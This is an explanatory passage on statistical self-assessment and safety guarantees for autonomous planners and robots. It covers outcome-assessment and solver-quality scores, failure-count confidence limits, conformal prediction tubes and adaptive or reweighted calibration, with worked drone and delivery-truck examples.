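score = (ratio − 1) / (ratio + 1)

The ratio can be anything from zero to infinity, and the last step rescales it to between −1 and 1. The score is 1 if every run beats the minimum, −1 if every run falls short, and 0 if the excess and the shortfall balance. (The general formula has a further parameter that makes the curve steeper or flatter around zero.)

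In one of the paper's test cases, the outcome is either 25 or −5 with equal probability, and the minimum is 0. The expected excess is 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 and the expected shortfall is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The ratio is 5, so the score is 4/6, or 2/3.

The ratio comes from finance, where analysts use it to rate investments. Israelsen and colleagues also considered cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model in which people give extra weight to losses and to rare extreme outcomes. This model describes human judgement more closely, but it requires hard-to-obtain curves for how each user values gains and losses. The ratio needs only the simulated outcomes and the minimum.

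Israelsen and colleagues keep the score separate from the planner's objective, because a designer can multiply all the rewards by ten without changing the planner's behaviour. Scaling the rewards this way does not change the meaning of a minimum reserve of 20 points.

### Different gambles with the same score

A mission with a 99% chance of +1 and a 1% chance of −19.8 also scores 2/3. Its expected excess is 0.99 and its expected shortfall is 0.198, so the ratio is again 5. A dispatcher would be unlikely to treat the two missions alike, because the first falls slightly short of the minimum half the time, while this one falls far short of it one time in a hundred.

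Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest several remedies. One is to raise each margin above or below the minimum to a power α before averaging. The ordinary score uses α = 1. With α = 2, large margins count for much more. With α = 0, the size of the margin doesn't matter, and the ratio becomes the odds of meeting the minimum.

| Outcomes | Score, α = 0 | Score, α = 1 | Score, α = 2 |
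|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or −5, equally likely | 0 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| +1 (99%) or −19.8 (1%) | 0.98 | 0.67 | −0.60 |

Changing α separates the two missions, but the second looks far better than the first with α = 0 and far worse with α = 2. The evaluator has to judge whether the frequency or the size of failures matters more, since this can't be calculated. Israelsen and colleagues prefer α = 1 because users can understand it as an average gain and an average loss.

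Another remedy is to compute the score for a range of minimum values. If the minimum rises from 0 to 2, the first mission's score falls only to 0.53, while the second mission's drops to −1 because its outcome can never exceed 1. A third remedy is to use separate thresholds for gains and losses. If only outcomes below −10 count as losses, the first mission scores 1 and the second 0.82.

### What the score adds to an average

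The expected excess minus the expected shortfall is the mean outcome minus the minimum. Their sum is the average distance of the outcomes from the minimum. The score can therefore also be written as

score = (mean − z*) / average of |z − z*|

The score's sign depends only on the mean outcome, and the spread affects only how far the score lies from zero. A positive score therefore shows that the average outcome is above the minimum, which is a weak standard for a mission where individual failures matter. With a minimum of 20 points, the drone that always lands with 30 scores 1. The one that lands with 33 on nine flights and 3 on the tenth also averages 30, but scores 0.75.

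The score is also not a probability of success. Here are the scores for the two policies in the earlier drone example, with a minimum of 20 points and bell-curve gusts:

| Route and policy | Flights with at least 20 points | Outcome score |
|---|---|---|
| Short route, policy A | 99.4% | 1.00 |
| Short route, policy B | 93.3% | 0.96 |
| Long route, policy A | 16% | −0.86 |
| Long route, policy B | 0.1% | −1.00 |

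Policy B fails a 95% standard on the short route despite its high score of 0.96, while the mission with a 99% chance of +1 would pass with a score of only 0.67. If the standard is a probability, the dispatcher needs the probability itself. It can be recovered from the α = 0 version of the score, which equals 2p − 1 for a chance of success p. Acharya and colleagues used that version with their learned forecasts.

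Israelsen and colleagues want the score to rise whenever a better policy raises the planner's expected return, but the α = 1 score doesn't always do so. A policy that earns 1 point on every run scores 1, while one that earns 25 or −5 points with equal probability scores 2/3, although its average return is ten times as high. A cautious evaluator may well prefer the first policy, but a planner built to maximise expected return will choose the second.

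Missing a rare failure also distorts the score. For the mission with a 1% chance of a −19.8 outcome, 37% of batches of 100 runs would contain no failures and give a score of 1 instead of 0.67.

### The doughnut truck

The main worked example is the truck that must cross a road network without meeting the motorcycle gang. Roadside sensors help locate the gang, and a human supervisor decides before each run whether to approve or cancel it. The truck loses 100 points per step and 1,000 if it is caught, and earns 1,000 for reaching its destination. Israelsen and colleagues set the minimum acceptable total at zero, so the truck must arrive uncaught within 1,000/100 = 10 steps to meet it.

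They simulated one network 10,000 times with a planner that had calculated the optimal policy exactly. The totals formed two peaks, one for deliveries and one for captures, with captures slightly more common. The outcome score was below zero.

Israelsen and colleagues attribute the low score to the road network and starting positions because the planner was optimal. The formula supports this. A negative score means the average total is below the minimum, and if the optimal policy has the highest possible average, no other planner could raise the score to zero. The supervisor would have to change the route, the starting point or the standard. This reasoning doesn't apply to a low positive score, because a more cautious policy with a lower average could score higher.

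This conclusion holds only if the simulator correctly models how the gang moves. It is also limited because the planner maximised discounted rewards while the score used undiscounted totals, so the policy with the highest discounted average need not have the highest total. The standard also favours speed over safety. A truck that arrives unharmed after 15 steps has a total of −500 and counts as a failure. Israelsen and colleagues point out that the penalty for each step makes the optimal policy riskier, so the score mainly measures how well the truck can reach its destination quickly.

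Another comparison used three road networks, with 1,000 runs on each. In the hardest, the truck could not avoid capture and the score was −1. In the second, it had a few ways to escape, and the score was higher but still poor. The third had several escape routes, and the score was much better. The planner was optimal in all three, so the differences came from the roads and the starting positions.

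### Ranking outcomes instead of adding up rewards

Generalized outcome assessment avoids the mixture of speed and safety in the total reward. The evaluator sorts all possible results into classes and numbers them from worst to best. If P(z) is the share of simulated runs in class z, and z* is the lowest acceptable class, then

ratio = Σ (z − z* + 1) P(z) over classes with z ≥ z*, divided by Σ (z* − z) P(z) over classes with z < z*

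The program rescales this ratio to between −1 and 1 as before. Without the "+1", results in the lowest acceptable class would count as zero. With only two classes, failure and success, the ratio is the odds of success.

For the drone, an evaluator might use these classes:

| Class | Result | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The drone is lost | 2% |
| 1 | It lands with less than 20 points | 8% |
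| 2 | It lands with at least 20 points, but the survey is incomplete | 20% |
| 3 | It lands with at least 20 points and a complete survey | 70% |

If class 2 is acceptable, the upper sum is 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.7 = 1.6 and the lower sum is 2 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.08 = 0.12. The ratio is 13.3 and the score is 0.86. If only a complete survey is acceptable, the upper sum is 0.7, the lower sum is 0.42 and the score falls to 0.25.

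These classes are easier for a dispatcher to discuss than reward points, but numbering them makes every step between classes equally large, so losing the drone counts as only one class worse than landing with 19 points. Adding classes can also change the score. If the evaluator splits class 3 into equal halves, for blurred and sharp photographs, the score with class 2 as the minimum rises from 0.86 to 0.88, although the drone flies as before. Evaluators should therefore fix the classes before they see the results and use the same ones for every planner they compare.

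*Generalizing Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* applies both kinds of outcome assessment to a simulated surveillance aircraft. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) reports fewer task failures when people saw the reward-based score.

### Solver quality

A low outcome score can also come from a bad planner. Israelsen and colleagues simulated the easiest of the three truck networks with a policy that had not fully converged. Every run had a negative total, so the outcome score was −1, the same as in the network where the truck could not escape. The supervisor would need to give the planner more computing time in the first case and cancel the delivery in the second.

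An outcome score is reliable only if the planner is good enough, which solver quality is meant to measure. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) compares solver quality to an athlete's ability, and outcome assessment to the athlete's view of how the game will end. A strong athlete may know that the game is lost, while a weak and naive one may misjudge the likely result.

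Planners can differ so much in design that their internal workings are hard to compare. One planner may assign a value to every state, while another considers only the states it could soon reach. The share of states a planner covers does not indicate its quality either, because it may cover them all badly. Israelsen and colleagues therefore compare the distributions of total reward that the planners produce on the same mission. Simulation can produce such a distribution for any planner, though it takes many runs.

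The squared Hellinger distance measures how far apart two distributions are:

H² = 1 − ∫ √(p(r) q(r)) dr

Here p(r) and q(r) are the probability densities of a total reward r under the two planners. If the distributions are identical, the integral is 1 and the distance is zero. If they do not overlap at all, the integral is zero and the distance is 1. For two bell curves with means μ_c and μ_t and standard deviations σ_c and σ_t,

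H² = 1 − √(2σ_cσ_t / (σ_c² + σ_t²)) × exp(−(μ_c − μ_t)² / (4(σ_c² + σ_t²)))

Here c is the candidate planner and t is a trusted reference planner. A distance is never negative, so the method adds the sign of μ_c − μ_t to show which planner is better. The sign is positive if the candidate earns more on average.

It also takes the overall scale of rewards into account. Two planners that earn almost exactly 1 and 2 points have distributions that barely overlap, so H is close to 1. But if rewards across many missions range from −1,000 to 1,000, a difference of one point hardly matters. The full calculation is

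f = |μ_c − μ_t| / (highest reward − lowest reward)

q = (sign of μ_c − μ_t) × √f × H

solver quality = 2 / (1 + e^(−5q))

The score lies between 0 and 2. A score of 1 means the planners are about equally good, and a lower score means the candidate is worse. In the example with 1 and 2 points, the better planner scores only 1.06.

These formulas correct two errors. The 2025 version subtracts the candidate's mean from the trusted planner's, which would give better planners lower scores; the 2018 version subtracts in the correct order. Both versions divide q by 5 in the last step, but also state that the score levels off when q is near 1 or −1. Multiplying by 5 fits that description, giving 1.99 and 0.01 at those points, whereas dividing gives only 1.10 and 0.90.

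In the drone example, the reward is the reserve at landing, which ranges over 40 points. Policy A is the trusted planner and policy B is the candidate. On the long route, the mean reserve is 16 for policy A and 8 for policy B, and both standard deviations are 4. H² is 0.39, f is 0.2 and q is −0.28, which gives policy B a solver quality of 0.39. On the short route, where the means are only 4 points apart, its solver quality is 0.74.

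If two planners have the same mean, f is zero and the score is exactly 1, however much their spreads differ. The steady drone and the one that sometimes lands with 3 points would count as equally good. The bell-curve formula also fits two-peaked results badly, like those of the truck. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that it may not suit such results and offer a version that compares histograms. This version measures the distance better but doesn't solve the problem with equal means.

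### When no optimal planner is available

The ideal reference would be an optimal planner, but if engineers could run one aboard the vehicle, they would not need the candidate. The trusted planner only has to be good, and it might be a slow program that needs more time and memory than the vehicle has.

Running even this planner for every new mission would take too long, so engineers run it in advance on a set of practice missions. They then train a surrogate, a model that predicts the mean and spread of the trusted planner's rewards from a few features of the mission. The idea comes from research on predicting how long an algorithm will take on a new problem. Before a real mission, the program simulates the candidate planner and compares its rewards with the surrogate's prediction.

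For the truck, Israelsen and colleagues trained the surrogate on 341 random road networks. It consisted of two small neural networks, one for the mean and one for the spread. Their only inputs were the number of intersections and the probability that the truck goes where its planner steers it. The researchers left out the distance to the destination and the gang's starting position, although they expect such features to matter. A truck that starts next to the gang can therefore get a low solver quality even if its planner is excellent, because the surrogate's prediction reflects an average starting position.

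The surrogate can also be wrong about a network unlike those in its training set. The 2018 paper by Israelsen and colleagues recommends that the surrogate report its own uncertainty, so that users know where to trust it. This uncertainty is different from the spread the surrogate already predicts, which is that of the trusted planner's rewards.

### The numerical tests

All the tests used Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates many sequences of moves from the current position and picks the most promising next move. The experimenters could easily make a planner better or worse by changing its search depth, the number of moves it looks ahead.

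On a network with 13 intersections, the trusted planner had a depth of 9. Candidates with depths of 6 to 10 scored about 1, and those with depths of 1 to 3 scored much lower. On a network with 45 intersections, the trusted planner had a depth of 25. Only the candidates with depths of 22 and 28 were about as good, and those with depths of 7 and 10 did very badly. The scores showed that a planner good enough for a small network may be unfit for a larger one. Both tests simulated the trusted planner directly, without the surrogate.

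On the larger network, a planner that looked only one move ahead unexpectedly scored 0.83, better than planners that looked 4 to 19 moves ahead. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the deeper planners detected enough danger to delay moving, and lost points for every step they waited. More search doesn't always produce a better policy, so search depth alone is a poor substitute for the score.

The other tests used the surrogate on the small network, with a trusted planner of depth 8. A planner of depth 3 scored slightly above 1 when the truck went where it was steered 25% of the time, and slightly below 1 when it did so 75% of the time. A planner of depth 1 was moderately worse than the trusted one at 25% and much worse at 75%. This makes sense, because looking ahead is less useful when the truck rarely follows the plan. A score above 1 can mean that the trusted planner is not optimal for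 that mission, or that the surrogate underestimates its performance.

Israelsen and colleagues then varied a second setting, which controls how readily the search tries less promising moves. The surrogate predicted unstable results for the trusted planner when the truck followed the steering less than 90% of the time. Below 65%, adjusting the search setting might not help much. Engineers designing a system could use such predictions to decide where they need another kind of planner.

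As a final check, they computed both scores for the 341 networks and simulated one delivery in each. Successful deliveries were more common where both scores were high. They plotted the results only after settling the formulas, so they had not adjusted the formulas to fit the plot. But they report no measure of how well the scores predicted success, and some deliveries succeeded, perhaps by luck, where both scores were low.

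In these tests, the scores mostly respond to changes in the mission and the planner as the designers intended. But the same model of the roads and the gang produced both the forecasts and the outcomes, so the tests don't show how well the scores predict real deliveries.

### Three factors without a full computation

As of the 2025 version, Israelsen and colleagues had no complete method for assessing model quality, alignment with user intent or past experience. These three mostly concern how people set up the planner's problem, and there is often no ready number to compare with a standard. Outcome assessment and solver quality use numbers the planner produces while working on a given problem.

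Model quality is the closest to being computable. Statistical tests can check how probable the records of past missions are under the planner's model, but no such records exist before the first mission in a new area. The tests are also harder to apply when the model is a neural network or a simulator without explicit transition probabilities.

A partial check is available once the mission has started. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) uses the surprise index, which adds up the probabilities of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. If a model gives probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2% to seeing zero, one, two and three craters, seeing two has an index of 0.02. The program recomputes the generalized outcome assessment whenever the index is below the paper's threshold of 0.05.

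They tested this in a simulation where a vehicle could deliver its cargo to any of three places, and craters or dust could block the way. In 100 attempts per condition, when the obstacles moved during the mission, a vehicle that reassessed its chances made significantly more deliveries than one that assessed them only at the start. There was no difference when the obstacles stayed put. The vehicle's model was an exact copy of the simulator apart from its outdated map, so the experiment did not test a model with wrong physics. Even a correct model will trigger some reassessments, because the index for a continuous measurement falls below 0.05 by chance on one check in 20.

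Alignment with user intent has two parts, correctness and coverage. Correctness is whether the planner's rewards rank outcomes as the user would. Existing methods that infer people's preferences from their choices could help measure it. Coverage is whether the planner's description of the mission includes everything the user cares about. Israelsen and colleagues know of no method for measuring coverage. This is hard partly because many descriptions can represent the same mission equally well, and a valid measure would have to give them all the same score.

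Past experience could reveal things the planner's model leaves out. For example, high fuel prices might lead the gang to abandon long chases or to wait in ambush where escape is difficult. This change may first appear in the missions of another truck or another company. To use that information, a program would have to determine which past missions are similar enough to count and how much weight to give them.

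### Combining the scores

Israelsen and colleagues suggest reporting the factors side by side or only the worst one. Listing them all makes the cause of a problem easier to see. A low outcome score with good solver quality suggests that the mission is hard, while low scores on both suggest a problem with the planner. Both interpretations assume that the model is right. Israelsen and Ahmed state that the methods for both computed factors treat the remaining factors as ideal, as if the program understood the user perfectly and its model described the task perfectly.

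Checking the scores against outcomes is therefore essential. Israelsen and colleagues report that DARPA's competency programme asked for four kinds of evidence: whether a self-assessment captures everything that affects performance, gets each effect right, and accurately predicts the level of performance, and whether the system maintains that level. The Brier scores in the Pusher and drone simulations measured only the accuracy of the predictions.

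A combined outcome score can also hide uncertainty about the environment. In the earlier example, policy A's landings from the long route average 19 points if the wind behind the ridge is mild and 13 if it is strong. The two winds are equally likely. With a minimum of 15 points, the outcome score is 0.86 for mild wind and −0.56 for strong wind, but 0.24 if the program mixes the simulated flights together. Separate scores for the two winds would give the dispatcher a reason to have the wind measured before deciding.

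## Statistical guarantees from a finite number of runs

A batch of simulated missions without a failure limits how high a planner's failure rate could plausibly be, but it can't prove that the planner never fails.

### Counting failures

Suppose every run fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

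(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

To claim with 95% confidence that a failure rate is under 1%, engineers need n clean runs, where 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05. The smallest such n is 299. Tests on physical robots are usually much smaller. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives upper limits on the failure rate of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. The 95% confidence means that, whatever the true failure rate, at most 5% of test batches will produce an upper limit below it.

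If some runs fail, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit is the value of p at which that many failures or fewer would occur 5% of the time. Supporting the 1% claim takes 473 runs if one fails and 628 if two fail. Under the rule in *CORE-RL* (2026), engineers run a reinforcement-learning policy under chosen noise settings and certify it only if this upper limit on its failure rate is no higher than a threshold set in advance. The simulated delivery vehicle would fail its 60% requirement under this rule, because the lower limit on its success rate is about 58%.

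Showing with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the drone's flights land with 20 points of reserve takes 59 flights without a failure. On the short route, policy B, which lands with that reserve on 93.3% of flights, would pass this test only 1.7% of the time. But policy A, which does so on 99.4% of flights, would fail it 31% of the time. Allowing one failure in 93 flights gives the same confidence and raises A's chance of passing to 89%.

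Engineers have to choose beforehand between a 59-flight test that allows no failures and a 93-flight test that allows one. If they start with the 59-flight test and fly 34 more whenever they see one failure, a policy that fails on exactly 5% of flights has a 7.5% chance of approval, instead of just under 5% with either test alone.

Comparing two policies takes even more runs. According to *Physical AI*, reliably distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials of each policy. Scoring partial progress can reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, cites a case where 18 trials with a continuous score established a difference that would have taken 80 pass-or-fail trials. But better average progress doesn't establish a lower rate of serious failures.

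### Independent runs and a fixed mix of missions

Simulated runs are independent if each one draws fresh random numbers, but real flights often aren't independent. *Physical AI* warns that shared setups, shared operators and continuous operation can make robot trials resemble each other. Suppose the drone makes 300 clean flights, 30 on each of ten days, and whether it fails depends only on the day's wind. The sample is then ten days, and the upper limit on the share of bad days is 26%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* applies the same reasoning to claims about unseen objects, where the sample size is the number of objects rather than the number of attempts.

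The runs must also come from the same mix of conditions as the missions. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), which supplements physical trials with simulated ones, assumes that the real test environments are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If one flight in ten takes the long route, 299 failure-free flights include only about 30 long ones. Those 30 show only that the failure rate on the long route is at most 9.5%, so a dispatcher sending the drone that way cannot rely on the 1% bound, which applies to the schedule as a whole.

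A change to the controller also restarts the count, even if it looks minor. *Physical AI* notes that changing the control rate or the length of the observation history alters the system under test.

### Conformal prediction for a whole flight

Failure counts reduce each flight to a yes or a no. Conformal prediction uses the size of past forecast errors to put a range around the next forecast. The forecasts can come from any model, such as a PETS ensemble or a diffusion model. The steps are:

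1. Collect n flights that played no part in training the model, and forecast each one.
2. Give each flight one score, the largest distance at any moment between the forecast and the actual position.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where δ is the allowed share of misses and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Draw a tube with that radius around the forecast for the next flight.

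With 199 calibration flights and 95% coverage, the rank is 200 × 0.95 = 190. If the 190th smallest score is 6 metres, the tube extends 6 metres from the forecast path in every direction.

The guarantee follows from symmetry. If the next flight comes from the same conditions as the other 199, its score is equally likely to have any of the 200 ranks, so it is among the 190 smallest with a probability of 190/200, or 95%. This requires the flights to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The scores don't have to follow a bell curve, and the model doesn't have to be accurate, although a poor model produces a wide tube. With fewer than 19 flights, the rank for 95% coverage is higher than the number of scores, and the tube has to be infinitely wide.

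*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses this score for a car near a pedestrian. The planner adds the tube's radius to the minimum distance and keeps the car that far from the pedestrian's forecast path. The same method works for the drone's battery if the score is the forecast reserve minus the actual reserve. If the 190th smallest score is 5 points, a flight with a forecast reserve of 26 points has a 95% guarantee of landing with at least 21 points.

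The unit of calibration has to be the whole trajectory. If each flight has 100 time steps, 199 flights provide 19,900 errors, but errors within one flight are related because the same wind affects many steps. Calibrating each time step separately also doesn't guarantee the same coverage for the whole flight. A tube with 95% coverage at every step would contain an entire 100-step flight only 0.6% of the time if misses at different steps were independent, and up to 95% of the time if they all occurred on the same flights. Calibrating on each flight's maximum error avoids this problem, because a flight whose largest error is within the tube's radius stays inside the tube throughout.

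### PlanCP

*Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty-Aware Planning with Diffusion Dynamics Model* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) presents PlanCP, an early use of conformal prediction with a learned planner. PlanCP builds on a diffusion model called Diffuser. During training, it adds a penalty based on a high quantile of the errors between planned and expert trajectories. This penalty gives no guarantee by itself, because the model is fitted to the same trajectories. After training, PlanCP uses 20% of the evaluation runs to compute an interval for the reward and the other 80% to test it.

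| Maze | Mean reward, Diffuser | Mean reward, PlanCP | Interval width, Diffuser | Interval width, PlanCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 113.9 | 116.4 | 25.36 | 21.74 |
| Medium | 121.5 | 128.5 | 9.08 | 10.22 |
| Large | 123.0 | 130.9 | 71.12 | 70.71 |

PlanCP earned more reward in all three mazes, but its interval was wider in one of them. Its interval was narrower on four of six data sets for simulated walking and running robots, and wider on the other two. Sun and colleagues did not test it on physical robots.

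The interval also covers only about 80% of rewards, not the 90% that its allowed failure rate of 10% suggests, because the published formula cuts off about 10% at each end. In the U-shaped maze, PlanCP's mean reward of 116.4 lies below its interval of 121.11 to 142.85, which can happen if a few runs do very badly. A dispatcher concerned about failures needs to know about those runs, so a one-sided lower limit would be more useful.

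### What the 95% averages over

Conformal coverage is an average over missions. If half the drone's flights are short and half are long, a tube could contain 99% of the short flights and 91% of the long ones and still have 95% coverage. Calibrating each route separately fixes this problem, but each route then needs enough flights of its own. No finite set of flights can provide a separate calibration for every combination of route, wind and payload.

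The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 199 flights, about one set in ten produces a tube that covers less than 93% of future flights. Using the 195th smallest score instead of the 190th gives 95% confidence that the tube covers at least 95% of future flights. With only 59 flights, using the largest score gives the same guarantee. This is the earlier 59-flight test with success defined as staying inside the tube.

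The tube covers the total forecast error, whatever caused it. A radius of 6 metres could come from gusts, from a model that underestimates drag or from a policy that picks headings at random. Conformal prediction can therefore help decide whether to fly, but engineers need other methods to work out how to improve the forecast.

### A mission guarantee from uncertain maps

*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied conformal prediction to a robot's map rather than its path. A simulated ground vehicle had to cross an unfamiliar area of 70 by 25 metres while staying at least 4 metres from people, 2 from trucks, 1 from cars and 0.5 from trees. Its software divides the area into cells and gives each cell a probability of containing each kind of object. These probabilities are unreliable, especially when a tree partly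 hides a person.

Each calibration environment gets one score, the largest value of 1 minus the probability the software gave a cell's correct label. The maximum covers all observed cells, all time steps and, in theory, all possible paths. If the threshold from the ranked scores is 0.9, a cell's set of possible labels includes every label with a probability of at least 0.1. The planner assumes the label in the set that requires the largest distance. If the planner can't find a safe path, the robot explores until the sets shrink.

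Sundarsingh and colleagues used 50 calibration environments, with ten paths in each to approximate the maximum over all paths. They chose the threshold to give 90% confidence in the coverage from that one calibration set. They tested on 61 environments. A mission succeeded if the robot reached its goal and kept all the required distances.

| Target | All map sets correct | Missions completed | Missions completed, uncalibrated sets |
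|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93.36% | 98.36% | 93.33% |
| 90% | 90.16% | 96.72% | 76.67% |
| 85% | 86.89% | 95.08% | 75.00% |

Missions succeeded more often than maps were correct because a wrong label often does not make a mission fail. A planner that treated the most likely label as correct completed only 65.57% of missions, but its paths were shorter, averaging 49 metres compared with 75 metres for the calibrated planner at the 95% target.

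The 98.36% success rate corresponds to one failure in 61 missions. This puts the lower limit on the true success rate at about 92.5%, so the result is consistent with the 95% target but does not independently confirm it. The mission guarantee depends on the mathematics, which assumes that the sensor sees in all directions and that exploration always resolves the uncertainty. The robot's camera had only a 90-degree view, although Sundarsingh and colleagues saw no failures caused by the narrower view.

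They also tested the planner with randomly placed trees and dawn- or dusk-like light, without recalibrating. At the 90% target, the share of correct maps fell to 80.33% and mission success to 93.44%. Mission success still met the target, but the guarantee no longer applied. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists similar external changes that can affect vehicles, including those in traffic density, visibility and social norms.

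### When changing the planner changes the data

A new planner can void the guarantee even if the environment stays the same. It takes the drone to different places, where the forecasts may be worse, and other people or vehicles may react to it. Because the map score of Sundarsingh and colleagues accounts for many paths, it depends less on any particular planner than a tube calibrated on one planner's flights does.

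Choosing a safety margin can be circular. A car's margin determines how it drives, its driving affects how a pedestrian walks, and the pedestrian's walk determines the margin the car needs. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift, a shift caused by a change to the system's own controller.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the guarantee fails completely. A point on a line must not go below zero. The model predicts that a positive control signal pushes the point up, but it actually pushes the point down. During calibration the control signal is always −0.3, which moves the point up, so every run is safe. These runs give an error bound of about 1.34 at 90% coverage. A controller that uses this bound as its safety margin applies a strong positive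 signal to keep the point away from zero. The model's error then exceeds the bound on every run, and every run ends below zero.

The same group's 2025 paper handles such changes by widening the tube before each update:

next radius = radius from the latest data + largest possible effect of the policy change

The second term depends on the next policy, which itself depends on the next radius. If the effect is at most κ times the change in radius, and the latest data call for a smaller radius, the solution is

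next radius = (q + κr) / (1 + κ)

where r is the present radius and q is the radius from the latest data. In a simulation with six quadcopters, r started at 8 metres, q was about 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6. The next radius was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres, and after five updates it was about 1 metre.

In the simulation with a car and a pedestrian, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues collected 1,000 runs after every update and aimed for 90% coverage. Their method maintained that coverage, but recalibrating after each update without the extra term let it fall to near zero in the early rounds before it recovered. In the quadcopter test, every method avoided all collisions, probably because the other quadcopters had been trained to avoid collisions and hardly reacted to the changes. This test therefore couldn't show whether the extra term was necessary.

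This guarantee requires a safe starting policy and a valid limit on how strongly a policy change can affect the trajectories. That limit grows exponentially with mission length, so the tube may be too wide to be useful on long flights. The guarantee also applies to each update separately. With 95% confidence in each of 20 updates, the chance of at least one invalid tube could in principle be as high as 100%.

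### Reweighting old flights

If engineers know the probabilities with which both policies choose actions, they can estimate the new policy's failure rate from the old policy's flights. They give each old flight a weight equal to the new policy's probability of its actions divided by the old policy's probability. At the ridge, suppose the old policy flies over half the time and round half the time, with failure rates of 2% and 6%. The new policy flies over 90% of the time. Flights over the ridge get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and flights round it get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so

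new failure rate = 0.5 × 1.8 × 2% + 0.5 × 0.2 × 6% = 2.4%

The weights of the individual actions multiply over a long flight. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to choose each of 100 actions, the flight's weight is almost 14,000, and a few such flights dominate the estimate. Reweighting also fails if the new policy does things the old one never did.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits the weights by capping how much more likely the new policy can make any action than a known safe policy does, then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. It raises the cap gradually and stops before the reweighted risk, plus an allowance for the untested next action, exceeds the user's limit. This avoids a common bias. Someone who estimates the risk of many policies and picks the boldest one that looks safe will tend to pick one whose risk the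 data understate.

The guarantee limits the average loss, up to a small extra term that depends on how much the chosen cap would change if one calibration example were replaced. It assumes exact weights, which require too much computation, so the experiments used approximations. The experiments covered medical question answering, data selection and biological sequence design, and none involved robots. Prinster and colleagues note that an average guarantee is less informative about whether a particular action is safe.

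### Adapting the radius during a mission

Adaptive conformal inference drops the assumption that past and future data are alike. It changes the radius after every prediction:

new radius = old radius + γ × (miss − α)

Here miss is 1 if the actual position fell outside the radius and 0 if it did not, α is the target miss rate and γ sets the step size. With γ = 0.1 metres and α = 0.1, the radius grows by 9 centimetres after a miss and shrinks by 1 centimetre after a hit. Adding up the changes over T predictions gives

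average miss rate = α + (final radius − starting radius) / (γT)

If the radius stays within limits, the last term shrinks towards zero as T grows, however the world changes. But the guarantee applies to the long-run average miss rate. If the radius grows by half a metre over 50 predictions, the miss rate is 20% instead of 10%, and all the misses could occur when the robot is closest to a person. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues (2026) therefore warn that adaptive methods generally do not guarantee a probability of safe control.

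*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares this approach with other ways of handling policies that change. Reweighting gives coverage on average. Repeated recalibration can converge to a stable state but does not guarantee coverage after each update. The paper's own method, like the widened tube, limits the effect of each update, and extends this to the missions of a whole team of robots.

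*SoNIC* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combined adaptive conformal inference with constrained reinforcement learning, which maximises reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit. A simulated robot had to cross a 12 by 12 metre area with 20 pedestrians who did not react to it. The program forecast five future positions for each pedestrian, kept an adaptive radius around each position, and gave these radii to the policy as inputs. The cost was how far the robot intruded into a buffer formed by the pedestrian's current position and the first two forecasts, which gave the policy more frequent feedback than collisions alone.

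Yao and colleagues trained each of their own versions with three random seeds and tested on 1,250 samples. For the earlier method, CrowdNav++, they used an already trained model.

| Method | Success | Collisions | Success with 20% rushing pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdNav++ | 86.80% | 13.20% | 71.92% |
| New training settings, no adaptive radii | 92.67% | 7.33% | 74.19% |
| Adaptive radii as inputs | 94.08% | 5.92% | 76.96% |
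| SoNIC, radii and cost limit | 96.93% | 2.93% | 87.17% |

More than half of the 10-point gain over CrowdNav++ came from new training settings, before the adaptive radii were added. In the normal crowd, using the radii as inputs added only 1.4 points, about the size of the variation between training seeds. The cost limit mattered most with rushing pedestrians, who moved at up to 2 metres per second, compared with a maximum of 1.5 in training. SoNIC also took longer to reach the goal, at 17.5 seconds compared with 14.1 for CrowdNav++. The researchers demonstrated it on a real robot in a crowd but did not report a success rate there.

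SoNIC's conformal guarantee applies only to how often pedestrians fall outside their forecast radii, so a dispatcher who needs a limit on collisions would still have to count the robot's collisions in independent test runs.

### Searching for rare failures

Counting failures becomes impractical when they are very rare. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 flights takes 29,956 runs without a failure. Importance sampling reduces this number by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they really occur and correcting for this by weighting each run, as in the reweighting of old flights. The weight is the real probability of the run's conditions divided by their probability in the test.

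Suppose gust strength follows a bell curve and the drone crashes when a gust is more than 3.72 standard deviations above average, which happens once in 10,000 flights. Estimating that rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about a million ordinary runs. If engineers instead centre the simulated gusts on that threshold, half the runs end in a crash, and about 420 weighted runs give the same precision.

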